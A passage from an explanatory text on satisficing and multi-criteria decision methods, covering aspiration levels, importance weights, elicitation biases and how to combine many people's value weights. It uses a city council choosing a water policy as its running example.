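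The user can also set limits on the probability of an event by treating the event as a value. If a final state counts 1 when the event has occurred and 0 otherwise, the expected total is the event's probability. A council could then require at least a 90% chance of *S* ≥ 0 and at most a 1% chance of a health score below 60. Each final state would have to record the scores reached along the way, which again makes the problem larger.

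Many plans usually fulfil an aspiration, so the agent needs some way to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring plans with less variable results, or actions that limit how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings. They advise against maximising any of these criteria and recommend some randomness instead. Simple criteria can lead to extreme behaviour. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most 6 a day. A rule meant to keep its remaining target away from the extremes makes it pick the maximum on the first two days. A similar rule for the daily harvest makes it do nothing for four days and then rush.

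Dima and colleagues expect that an agent that doesn't know the probabilities could learn the reference policies by trial and error. They report encouraging preliminary experiments with one value, but in the corrected version of their paper, from February 2025, they still leave the case of several values to future work.

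## Choosing and revising aspiration levels

The council's aspiration levels of 60, 70, 50 and 40 have had no justification so far. Aspiration levels don't help the council decide which policies to adopt if they are so high that none pass or so low that all do.

### Levels that are too high or too low

The council's levels give a cutoff of 59 for weighted-sum utility. The policies' utilities run from 58.5 for No change to 68.5 for Tariff, so the weighted rule accepts some policies and rejects others only if the cutoff lies in that narrow range. If the council raised every level by 10 points, the cutoff would be 69 and no policy would pass. If it lowered every level by 1 point, the cutoff would be 58 and all four would pass.

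A small change to one aspiration level can change which policies are acceptable. If the council lowers the level for sustainability from 60 to 58, the aggregate score of No change rises from −0.5 to +0.3, and the council has to accept a policy it had rejected. The two targets differ by only half a percentage point of water use, and the council would struggle to justify choosing one over the other. Simon's rule is even more sensitive here, because raising any one level by 3 points would rule out Subsidy, the only policy that passes.

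Aspiration levels that seem modest individually can be impossible to reach together. Güth (2008), in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, calls a set of levels *satisfiable* if at least one available choice reaches all of them. His example is an investor who divides her money between a bond and a risky asset and sets one level for good times and another for bad. Suppose she has €100, the bond pays back €1.10 per euro, and the risky asset pays back €1.50 in good times and €0.60 in bad. To have at least €100 in bad times, she can put no more than €20 into the risky asset. To have at least €126 in good times, she must put in at least €40, so she can't reach both levels. If she lowers the level for good times to €118, she can reach both only by putting exactly €20 into the risky asset. If she lowers it to €114, she can put in anything from €10 to €20.

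When someone makes the same choice many times, an unreachable level also makes it harder to learn which option is best. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study a program that repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown success rates. To score an action, the program subtracts the aspiration level from the action's average result, then multiplies the difference by the number of times it has tried the action. It takes the action with the highest score. While every action's average is below the level, all the scores are negative and rarely tried actions tend to score closer to zero, so the program keeps returning to them.

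Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time, another succeeds 40% of the time, and the aspiration level is 70%. Three tries of the better action lower its score as much as one try of the worse action does, so the program keeps giving the worse action about a quarter of its tries. With a level of 90%, that share rises to three-eighths. With a level of 50%, the program eventually settles on the better action. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) examine the same rule and find that the program loses less in simulations if it adjusts an unattainable level based on its results.

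The level of 50% is special because it lies midway between the two success rates. At such a level only the best action is satisfactory, so satisficing and optimising coincide. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derive, with some approximations, a fixed limit on the total expected loss in this case, however long the program runs. But setting the level there requires knowing the two highest success rates, which the program is meant to discover.

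### The cost of looking further

Search costs offer a way to calculate a level. Suppose options turn up one at a time, with utilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and examining each one costs the equivalent of 2 points. Let *R* be the utility at which the searcher is indifferent between taking an option and looking at one more. The next option beats *R* with probability (100 − *R*)/100. If it does, it is better by (100 − *R*)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is the product of the two, and at the stopping level it equals the cost:

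(100 − *R*)² / 200 = 2

This gives (100 − *R*)² = 400, so *R* = 80. She should accept the first option that scores at least 80. The level stays the same throughout the search because the points deducted per look and the range of future options stay the same. If each look deducted 8 points, the level would fall to 60, and if it deducted half a point, the level would rise to 90.

| Level | Average number of looks | Search cost | Average utility accepted | Net result |
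|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 40 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

Setting the aspiration level 20 points too low loses 5 points, while setting it 15 points too high loses 22.5. With options spread like this, a searcher who is unsure of the right level should err on the low side.

The calculation sets a level for total utility but not a unique level for each value. Levels of 80 on all four values produce a cutoff of 80, but so do levels of 100, 80, 60 and 40. Under Simon's rule the separate levels matter, but the council can't just use 80 for each. If the four scores were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100, only one option in 625 would reach 80 on all four, and finding it would use up 1,250 points on average.

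The searcher also needs to know how good future options are likely to be, which was Simon's reason for doubting that real sellers calculate their levels in this way. She can do without this knowledge if she knows how many options are coming. Artinger and colleagues describe a classic result for someone who can only rank the options she has seen and can't return to one she has passed over. For the best chance of getting the best option, she should let the first 37% go by and then take the first one that is better than all of them. The best of those early options serves as her aspiration level. About 37% of the time, the best option is among the early ones, and she then has to take the last option. If she instead wants a good result on average, she should start choosing sooner.

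Finally, the council would have to express the burden of searching in the same units as its scores, for example by deciding how many points of aggregate score would justify a month of simulation. This is also a value judgement, and the search formula does not supply it.

### Adjusting to success and failure

A searcher who can't calculate an aspiration level can start with a guess and correct it. Artinger and colleagues turn Simon's idea of rising and falling aspirations into a procedure. The searcher sets a level, takes the first option that reaches it and, if none does within a fixed period, changes the level by a fixed amount and keeps searching. Used-car dealers set prices this way. They start high, wait, and cut the price by a set margin until the car sells, and they wait less time where more competitors are nearby.

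Instead of a single number, this procedure needs a starting level, a waiting time and a step size. Suppose the council begins by requiring an aggregate score of 10, which no policy reaches. If it lowers the requirement by 2, only Tariff passes, but if it lowers it by 5, Rationing passes too and the council may adopt that instead. Dealers can learn good step sizes by selling many cars, but a council that chooses a water policy once a decade gets little practice.

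The aspiration level also affects how willing people are to try something new. In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) propose that people judge an option by how similar choices turned out in the past. Their theory needs a default value, which they also interpret as the aspiration level. Shinriki and colleagues show that the learning program described above can be understood in a similar way, as if it estimated each action by averaging the observed results with the aspiration level, and gave the level more weight when the action has had a smaller share of the tries. A high level therefore makes unfamiliar options look promising, while a low one favours those that have already done well enough.

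### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

The German economist Reinhard Selten developed a procedure for revising several aspiration levels without reducing the goals to one scale, which he published with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) gives a more formal version in English. In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), Selten argues for the procedure on the grounds that utility theory demands consistent preferences, and checking a large body of preference judgements for consistency belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. He concludes that people can't make decisions as utility theory requires and need a theory of good procedures that don't optimise.

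In his theory, each goal has an ordered set of possible levels. The decision maker picks one level for each goal and checks whether any available plan reaches all of them. If one does, she raises the level of her most urgent goal by one step. If that is impossible, she tries the next most urgent goal. When she can't raise any level without making the combination unreachable, she stops and carries out the plan. If her starting levels are out of reach, she lowers the level of one goal, the *retreat variable*, until some plan reaches them all, and then tries to raise levels again.

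Suppose the council cares only about sustainability and affordability, and the possible aspiration levels for each are 10 points apart. The outcome depends on the levels it starts with and which one it changes first.

| Starting levels (sustainability, affordability) | First change | Final levels | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | raises sustainability | 100, 40 | Rationing |
| 60, 40 | raises affordability | 60, 50 | Subsidy |
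| 80, 60 | lowers affordability | 100, 40 | Rationing |
| 80, 60 | lowers sustainability | 40, 70 | No change |

The council never states how much affordability a point of sustainability is worth, but its order of urgency and choice of retreat variable influence the result as much as weights would. The distance between rungs also affects the result. A policy that scored 69 for sustainability and otherwise matched Subsidy would dominate it, but both would reach the same rungs, so the council might still adopt Subsidy.

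The procedure also doesn't compare its stopping point with other possible ones. Selten presents this as a strength, since the comparison would require a utility function that the decision maker lacks. It is a weakness for a council that has approximate weights, because those weights might show that a different stopping point was clearly better. A council that used the procedure to set its aspiration levels and then applied the aggregate score would be trading off goals that it had just treated as not comparable.

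Selten extends the method to uncertainty by making risk one of the goals. In one of his experiments, participants ran a financial institution and could choose, as an aspiration level, the highest default rates on its investments that it should survive. They decided which default rates to prepare for without having to estimate how likely those rates were. A water council could likewise choose the longest drought its reservoirs should withstand.

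### Comparison with past results and peers

Firms often judge their results against their own record and against competitors. In 1963 the American organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March built this into their behavioural theory of the firm. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write their formula as

*Aₜ* = *b₁Aₜ₋₁* + *b₂Pₜ₋₁* + *b₃Cₜ₋₁*

Here *Aₜ* is the new level, *Aₜ₋₁* the previous one, *Pₜ₋₁* the firm's last result and *Cₜ₋₁* the last result of comparable firms. The three weights add up to 1.

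Suppose the city aimed for a 15% cut in water use last time and achieved 11%, while similar cities achieved 17%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on these three figures, the new target is 14.2%, or 56.8 points on the council's scale. Because the city's earlier shortfall lowered the target, the aggregate score of No change rises to about +0.8, and that option now passes.

Other formulas give different results for the same facts. In what Sinha and colleagues call the switching model, a firm that trails its industry aims for the industry average, and one that leads it aims slightly above its own record. The city trails other cities, so its target becomes a 17% cut in water use, or 68 points. The options No change and Subsidy now both fail, with scores of −3.7 and −1.2. A third model keeps separate aspiration levels for the firm's own record and for its peers. Subsidy, which cuts water use by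 15.5%, would then beat the city's record but fall short of the other cities, so the council would still have to decide which comparison counts.

Sinha and colleagues fitted these models to the sales targets of MBA teams running simulated battery firms, and the model with separate levels fitted best. The weights in Cyert and March's formula summed to only 0.78, and the weight on the previous target was negative. The simulation bankrupted teams that repeatedly missed their own targets, which gave teams a strong reason to set lower ones. The result may therefore not apply to firms that can miss targets with less risk.

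A level that follows past results can also drift. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), the level is the improvement a manager requires, and it moves towards the firm's latest change in performance. After a decline, it can become negative. Suppose a manager requires an improvement of 2 points, performance falls by 6, and the new level is the average of the two. The level is now −2, so the manager will accept a further loss of 2 points. If performance then falls by 2 points every year, the level stays at −2, and the firm can decline indefinitely while still meeting the manager's requirement.

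A shortfall can instead raise later aspirations if the original target stays in force. If the city planned to cut water use by 15 percentage points over five years and managed only 1 point in the first, it would need 3.5 points in each remaining year instead of 3. The agent that Dima and colleagues designed adjusts its aspirations after each step on the same principle.

The council can look up its past results and those of its peers, but these show what is usual, which may not be good enough. If every city in the region were draining the same aquifer, the council could match their average and still be depleting it.

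### Setting levels with the options in view

Interactive methods let the decision maker see what is possible before she commits. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes the two sets of scores that usually define the range. The *ideal point* combines the best attainable score on each value, and the *nadir point* combines the worst scores found among undominated options. For the council's policies, the ideal point is 100, 85, 70 and 60, and the nadir point is 40, 50, 40 and 20. No policy reaches the ideal point, but the council can see that a level of 90 for health would be unattainable and that a level of 40 for affordability would exclude nothing.

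The council then states its levels, and a computer returns an undominated policy close to them, for example by maximising Wierzbicki's achievement function. If the council asks for 80, 80, 60 and 50, the function with a small *ε* selects Tariff, which scores 45 for affordability and 20 for convenience. If the council dislikes this result, it can lower its levels for sustainability to 60 and health to 70, and the function then selects Subsidy. By trying different levels, the council learns how much water saving it must give up for a policy that is affordable and convenient enough.

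Researchers have developed several versions of this dialogue. In STEM, from 1971, the decision maker looks at a compromise and says which objectives she would relax. In NIMBUS, she sorts the objectives into those to improve, those to improve up to a stated level, those to keep as they are, and those that may get worse or change freely. NAUTILUS starts from a poor solution and improves it step by step, so she discovers the trade-offs as they become unavoidable. In Ceyhan's system, she describes what she wants in ordinary language, and a language model translates this into levels or other settings for the optimiser. The model sometimes mistranslated requests in a trial on assigning couriers to orders, and Ceyhan concludes that users should be able to see and correct the numbers.

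As Ceyhan notes, these methods assume that people can give stable answers in the form each method requires. They also change the purpose of aspiration levels. A council that adjusts its levels until it likes the resulting policy is using them to steer a search, so it can't use the final levels to judge whether the policy is good enough. To judge that, it needs a standard that doesn't come from the available policies. If all four policies were poor, the ideal and nadir points would only mark out a range of poor results.

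### Needs, expert standards and agreement

Some aspiration levels don't depend on the available options. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive. If it visits its feeding ground once a day, the ground has to provide food on at least half of those visits, whatever the other grounds are like.

Laws and safety standards often express needs of this kind, but many of them, such as the legal limit for lead in drinking water, work better as veto floors. The council could then set an aspiration level for water quality that is stricter than the legal limit.

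Experts can choose which quantities to test and use data to set the exact levels. Artinger and colleagues report a scheme developed for the Bank of England to identify banks at risk of failing. It classifies a bank as vulnerable if its leverage ratio, roughly its capital as a share of its assets, is below 4.1%, and looks at other measures only if the bank passes that test. The scheme predicted failures best when experts chose the measures and their order and a statistical method set the levels. This works because researchers can check the levels against records of which banks failed or survived, whereas there is no comparable record of which cities were convenient enough.

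People who disagree about an aspiration level can negotiate. Güth describes experiments in which each side listed its aspiration levels before bargaining, from its opening demand down to the point where it would break off talks. The two sides usually moved down the same number of levels. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) proposes judging the fairness of a deal by the parties' aspiration levels instead of by the price alone.

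Suppose an environmental group wants a level of 80 for sustainability but would accept 70, then 60, and a tenants' association wants 70 for affordability but would accept 60, then 50. No policy reaches both initial levels, and none does after each side makes one concession. After two concessions each, the levels are 60 and 50, and Subsidy reaches both. But making the same number of concessions is fair only if the concessions are comparable. If the environmental group had listed 80, 78 and 76, it would have given up 4 points while the tenants gave up 20. An agreement also binds only those who took part, and the people who will pay for water in twenty years did not take part.

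### Whether adjustable levels can justify any choice

If the council may revise its levels, a critic can object that it will choose the policy it wants and then find levels to match. Under Simon's rule, the council can easily do this for any undominated policy by setting the levels at that policy's scores. The policy will then pass, and all policies with different scores will fail. For example, levels of 40, 75, 70 and 60 make No change the only acceptable policy.

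The plain weighted rule allows less of this. With fixed weights, changing the aspiration levels only moves the cutoff. No change has the lowest utility, so it can pass only if the other three policies do too. The council could still adopt it, but everyone would see that the other three scored higher. The council would have to alter the weights as well, or introduce caps or floors, to favour No change more effectively.

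Güth also criticises research on satisficing for offering a flexible "language" for explaining decisions after the fact, when he would prefer a precise hypothesis that evidence can contradict. He proposes asking people for their aspiration levels directly and giving them a reason to answer carefully. Under his scheme, a participant who reaches her level receives exactly that amount, and one who misses it receives much less. Someone who asks for €60 and achieves €75 is paid €60, so she gains nothing by asking for too little and may end up with almost nothing if she asks for too much.

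A council can't be paid in this way, but it can publish its levels before anyone scores the policies. It may then commit itself to levels that no policy can reach, which interactive methods try to prevent. To deal with this, it could also publish how it will revise the levels, for example by lowering the one for convenience first, 5 points at a time. It should then record every change and the reason for it. It would have a reason to lower the level for sustainability if it learned that a 15% cut was technically impossible, but not if it learned only that the mayor's preferred policy had failed.

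The council can also report how far each level would have to move to change a verdict. The table gives these turning points with the other three levels unchanged. "None" means that no level between 0 and 100 would change the verdict.

| | Sustainability (now 60) | Health (now 70) | Affordability (now 50) | Convenience (now 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff fails above | 83.75 | none | 97.5 | none |
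| Rationing fails above | 77.5 | 93.3 | 85 | none |
| Subsidy fails above | 65 | 76.7 | 60 | 60 |
| No change passes at or below | 58.75 | 68.3 | 47.5 | 35 |

If the level for sustainability were 70, Tariff and Rationing would still pass but Subsidy would not. If every level were wrong by up to 2 points, the aggregate scores would shift by at most 2 points because the weights add up to 1, so Tariff, Rationing and Subsidy would still pass, while No change could pass or fail. The council can therefore accept the first three without justifying a level of 60 rather than 58, but it would need to justify that choice to reject No change.

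## Choosing importance weights

A council that has set its aspiration levels still has to justify its weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which requires knowing what the weights measure.

### Why a weight needs a scale

Weights are rates of exchange between scales, so a councillor who says that health matters twice as much as cost has not put a price on better health until the points on each scale are defined. With weights of 2 and 1, a point of health is worth €20,000 if a point of cost represents €10,000, but €200,000 if a point of cost represents €100,000.

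The same thing can happen to the water policies. Another official might score sustainability by starting at 50 and adding two points for each percentage point of water saved, instead of starting at zero and adding four. This turns a score of *x* into 50 + *x*/2. The aspiration level of 60 becomes 80, which still represents a 15% cut.

| | Original score *S* | New scale, weight 0.4 | New scale, weight 0.8 | Deviations divided by aspiration levels |
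|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | +9.5 | +5.5 | +9.5 | +0.13 |
| Subsidy | +2 | +1.6 | +2 | +0.03 |
| Rationing | +7 | −1 | +7 | +0.12 |
| No change | −0.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.02 |

With the weight still at 0.4, Rationing now fails and No change passes, even though only the scale has changed. A point on the new scale represents twice as much water, so its weight has to double to 0.8 to restore every score. Similarly, a cap of 10 points on the surplus would have to be reduced to 5.

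*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that if the weights in a weighted average stay constant, the ranking of the options depends on the scoring scales.

The last column of the table shows a less obvious change of scale. The council might express each surplus or shortfall as a fraction of the aspiration level, so that Tariff exceeds the sustainability target by a third. This replaces each weight *wᵢ* with *wᵢ*/*aᵢ*, so it is not a neutral way to make the values comparable. Convenience has the lowest aspiration level, so it gains influence relative to the other values, and No change just passes.

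Dividing by the aspiration level also requires a scale with a natural zero, which subtraction does not. If a councillor raised the level for health from 70 to 90, each health point would have 22% less effect, which she is unlikely to have intended.

### Exchange rates and votes

In ordinary speech, an importance weight sounds like a fact about the value itself, not an exchange rate between values. The weight can also be read as the number of votes a value gets for or against a policy.

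Suppose each value votes for the policies that reach its aspiration level, and a policy needs more than half of the total weight.

| | Values in favour | Share of the vote | Verdict by vote | Verdict by *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | sustainability, health | 0.7 | good enough | good enough |
| Subsidy | all four | 1 | good enough | good enough |
| Rationing | sustainability | 0.4 | not good enough | good enough |
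| No change | health, affordability, convenience | 0.6 | good enough | not good enough |

The same four weights lead to opposite verdicts on Rationing and No change. Rescoring sustainability would not change the vote, because the aspiration level would move with the scores. The drawback is that the vote does not reflect how far a policy is above or below an aspiration level.

Each rule needs its own kind of weight.

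| Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Aggregate score, weighted-sum utility, weighted goal programming | exchange rates between points |
| Outranking, counting the values satisfied | votes |
| Lexicographic rules, goal programming with priorities | an order of importance |
| Elimination by aspects | the chance of considering each aspect first |
| Simon's rule | no weights |

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, stress that analysts must ask questions that fit the kind of weight a method uses. A resident who says health is "very important" may mean that no policy should neglect it. If the council multiplies her answer by a surplus, it treats her remark as a statement of how much of another value she would trade for health, which she never gave.

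### Asking about swings and trade-offs

In swing weighting, which Sun and colleagues credit to Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, the council compares specific improvements. It imagines a policy that scores 40, 50, 40 and 20, the worst score that any of the four policies receives on each value. It then decides which one of these scores it would most like to raise to the best available.

Say it chooses to raise sustainability from 40 to 100, and gives this swing a rating of 100. It rates the other swings in proportion: 44 for raising health from 50 to 85, 25 for raising affordability from 40 to 70, and 17 for raising convenience from 20 to 60. Dividing each rating by the number of points the swing covers gives the weight of one point. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.4 for sustainability, 0.3 for health, 0.2 for affordability and 0.1 for convenience.

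The ratings depend on the range of scores, so they have to change when the range does. If the city withdraws Rationing, health varies only between 72 and 85. At the same exchange rates, the swing in health drops from second place to last, just behind convenience. A council that kept its old ratings because it was sure health mattered more than convenience would value a point of health at 1.35 points of sustainability instead of 0.75.

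*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people changed their weights too little when the range of outcomes changed. The error was smaller when researchers derived the weights by regression than when they asked people directly for ratios of importance.

The trade-off procedure, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, obtains exchange rates more directly. The council first considers a policy with the best health score, 85, and the worst score on everything else. It then lowers health to 50 and raises sustainability from 40 until the new policy seems as good as the first. If that happens at about 66, a gain of 26 points in sustainability is worth a gain of 35 in health, so a point of health is worth about three quarters of a point of sustainability. Two more comparisons, for affordability and convenience, give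 the remaining weights.

These answers have a clear meaning, but they are hard to give. Few councillors will know whether they are indifferent at 66 or at 60, and answering 60 instead of 66 would make a health point worth about 0.57 points of sustainability instead of 0.75.

### Simpler questions

Several methods require less of the people choosing the weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, developed by the American mathematician Thomas Saaty, people compare values two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other. Four values require six comparisons, and the method computes the weights that fit them as well as possible. Three comparisons would be enough to set the weights, but the extra ones reveal contradictions. If a councillor rates sustainability twice as important as affordability and affordability twice as important as convenience, she should rate sustainability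 four times as important as convenience. If she answers six, her ratings are inconsistent and she should review them.

The best–worst method needs only five comparisons for four values, because it compares each value with the most important one and the least important one. Neither method solves the problem of scale, because a person can answer "how many times as important" consistently without having thought about how much of each value is at stake.

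A council might only be able to rank its values. Rank-sum weighting gives four ranked values weights in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the council's weights. Another formula averages every set of weights that fits the ranking, and gives about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Under these weights the same three policies pass, but Rationing scores +13.3 and overtakes Tariff, which scores +12.5. The council therefore can't tell from the ranking alone which of the two is better. It must also rank either points on the stated scales or swings. If it ranks swings, it must divide the resulting weights by the ranges.

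The simplest choice is to weight every value equally. In 1979 the American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for equal weights in prediction. Equally weighted predictors on a common statistical scale forecast outcomes such as students' grades about as well as predictors with carefully fitted weights, and often better than experts did.

The council can take little reassurance from that finding. With equal weights, all four policies pass, and No change comes first with +6.25, ahead of Tariff with +2.5. Weights make little difference when good scores tend to occur together, as a student's test results often do. Between any two undominated policies, a better score on one value always comes with a worse score on another, so the weights matter much more. The council also has no record of the right answer, whereas Dawes could check his predictions against later grades.

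### What tests of these methods have found

There are no correct importance weights to compare people's answers with, so researchers usually test whether irrelevant changes in the questions alter the weights. Sun and colleagues did this with 336 people choosing an apartment by its rent and its distance from work and from a shopping centre. They suspected *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. In the trade-off procedure, people start from the worst level of one value and improve it until two options seem equal, so anchoring would make them stop too soon.

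Each person's weights were calculated in three ways: from comparisons with the most important value, from comparisons with the least important value, and from both sets of answers combined.

| Comparisons with | Most important value | Middle value | Least important value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most important value | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| the least important value | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| both | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

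The average weight of the middle value was about a fifth higher in the second row than in the first. For one participant, the weight differed by 0.66. The two versions shared one of their two questions, so changing the other was enough to produce these differences.

Sun and colleagues conclude that combining the comparisons reduces the bias. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the bias, because a method that fits both sets of answers tends to produce weights between those that each set gives alone. With three values, the method's weight for the least important value must equal the figure in the second row. The combined weights may well be closer to what people want, but the experiment had no independent measure of that.

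People also tend to give all the values similar weights. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* tested five methods on 146 university students choosing a means of public transport. The analytic hierarchy process and the best–worst method showed less of this bias than swing weighting, direct allocation of points, and SMART, a rating method that starts from the least important value. The question used in swing weighting is better suited to the aggregate score, but the method seems more prone to this bias.

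How the council divides up its values can also affect the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. They suggested that spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

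*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers an explanation based on anchoring. People start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them and then adjust too little. Suppose a councillor's considered weights for four values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with affordability at 0.2, but she moves only halfway towards them from equal weights of 0.25. She then gives affordability 0.225. If the questionnaire splits affordability into monthly bills and the cost of appliances, each worth 0.1 to her, she starts from 0.2 for each of the five items and gives the two parts 0.15 each, which raises affordability's total weight to 0.3.

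An analyst who knew how far people adjust could work backwards to the considered weights, but this is hard to estimate, especially for one person. Small errors matter here, because raising affordability's share from 0.2 to about 0.22, with the other weights shrinking in proportion, is enough for No change to pass.

Later work suggests the bias is less uniform. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups don't describe individual behaviour, and that averaged weights tend to be fairly even anyway. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), splitting a value could raise or lower its weight and change the order of importance. So a council can't subtract a standard correction from the weight of every value it has split.

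It is also unclear how often such biases affect real decisions. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting* (2000), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen were surprised to find no reports of these biases from applications, but thought that analysts had probably ignored the risk. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (2018), Marttunen, Belton and Lienert found that most research on bias in these methods was 15 to 30 years old.

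Splitting has a similar effect on choices between gambles, where people weigh possible events rather than values. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an experiment with real payments in which dividing an event into two made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in that event. The weights should have followed the probabilities, which had not changed. There is no such standard for weighting values, but a council can still elicit its weights twice, with affordability whole and with affordability split, and see whether the verdicts change.

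### Combining the weights of many people

Even perfect elicitation would give a city as many sets of weights as it has residents. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a way to combine them, with a view to artificial agents that serve people who disagree. Their method handles people's preferences between values separately from their views on which actions promote each value. For each quantity, it looks for the figure *r* that minimises

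(*v₁* · |*r₁* − *r*|*ᵖ* + … + *vₙ* · |*rₙ* − *r*|*ᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

where *rᵢ* is person *i*'s figure and *vᵢ* is that person's influence. This is the kind of distance measure that goal programming uses for shortfalls, with people in place of values. The minimisation is a form of regression, which a computer can solve for any *p* from 1 upwards.

Suppose five residents with equal influence assign weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to affordability, and each divides the remaining weight among the other values in the same proportions as the council.

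| *p* | What the method finds | Weight of affordability | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the median | 0.20 | not good enough |
| 2 | the mean | 0.26 | good enough |
| infinity | the midpoint between the extremes | 0.35 | good enough |

The researchers call the first compromise utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and the last egalitarian, because it minimises the largest disagreement. Raising *p* gives more influence to the resident who cares most about affordability. In this example, the choice of *p* determines whether the city may leave its water policy unchanged.

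Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 34 European countries, as an illustration rather than a study of European opinion. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who called religion important. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives results for more values of *p*. When each country's influence is proportional to its population, the combined preference for religiosity is 0.444 at *p* = 1, 0.495 at *p* = 2 and 0.521 at *p* = 3. The result therefore switches from favouring permissiveness to favouring religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3.

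As *p* tends to infinity, the compromise preference approaches 0.58 whether or not the countries are weighted by population, because the influence weights drop out of the formula. This is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22. The other 32 countries could change their views within that range without affecting the result. This is a strange kind of equality, but it keeps the largest distance between any country and the compromise as small as possible.

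A second case used the answers of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, who divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. From these answers the researchers estimated how each resident ranked five values. With *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness tied for first with protecting nature and the landscape. With *p* = 2, cost-effectiveness came first alone. With *p* at infinity, all five values tied at the middle of the scale, so the ranking could no longer guide a choice. Compared with *p* = 1, setting *p* at infinity cut the largest disagreement from three places in the ranking to two, but raised the average disagreement by about 8%.

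The extreme settings of *p* did even worse at combining residents' views on which values were relevant to which policy. No value had majority support as relevant to any policy, so *p* = 1 marked every value as irrelevant to every policy. At *p* = ∞, every entry was 0.5. Only intermediate settings reflected the 45% of residents who linked leadership to letting the municipality take charge.

To choose *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend finding the setting whose result is equally far from both extremes, which was about 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one. They also advise comparing the average and largest disagreements at each setting. A council can then see how each choice affects both, but it still has to decide how much extra disagreement the majority should accept for the sake of a minority.

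In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend *p* = 1 when participation is high and representative, and *p* = ∞ when a decision greatly affects a minority, such as whether to replace stairs with ramps. They suggest that a moderate *p* could partly correct for low and unrepresentative turnout, as in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Only about 6.5% of residents voted in Paris in 2023, and wealthier people are more likely to take part in such votes.

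Raising *p* helps under-represented residents only if they also hold unusual views, because it favours anyone whose views are far from the rest, including a wealthy resident with an extreme opinion. If the city knows which groups are under-represented, it can correct for turnout more directly by giving more weight to participants from those groups and keeping *p* low enough for the weights to matter.

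Abia Alonso and colleagues also warn against averaging when people mean opposite things by the same word. Some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, so a combined view of security might match nobody's. They propose treating personal and public security as separate values. This makes the question clearer, but splitting the value in two may raise the total weight that people give to security.

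A compromise on weights also does not guarantee a compromise on decisions. If the council averages its own weights with those of the low-income household that cares most about affordability, all four water policies pass, but Subsidy is the only one that both accept under their own weights. For cases like this, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest choosing the combined value system whose decisions differ least from the ones individuals would make. They have not yet built a method for doing this, and they expect it to need more data and computation than the general method.

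A city could instead ask a panel of residents to discuss the weights. Discussion can reveal that people are using a word differently, and nobody has to estimate each resident's weights beforehand. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that the results depend on who takes part, and that groups can drift towards conformity or polarisation. For the aggregate score, the panel would also have to discuss exchange rates between stated improvements, such as how large a rise in the price of water is acceptable for a given gain in health. The Dutch rankings could not supply these rates, because they show that cost-effectiveness comes first but not how much a point of it is worth relative to the other criteria.

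## What has been observed in people and in simulated agents

The experiments on importance weights are based on the assumption that people trade one value against another. It is hard to tell whether people actually choose this way, and whether they stop at an option that is good enough, because different rules often lead to the same choice.

### Why choices reveal so little about the rule

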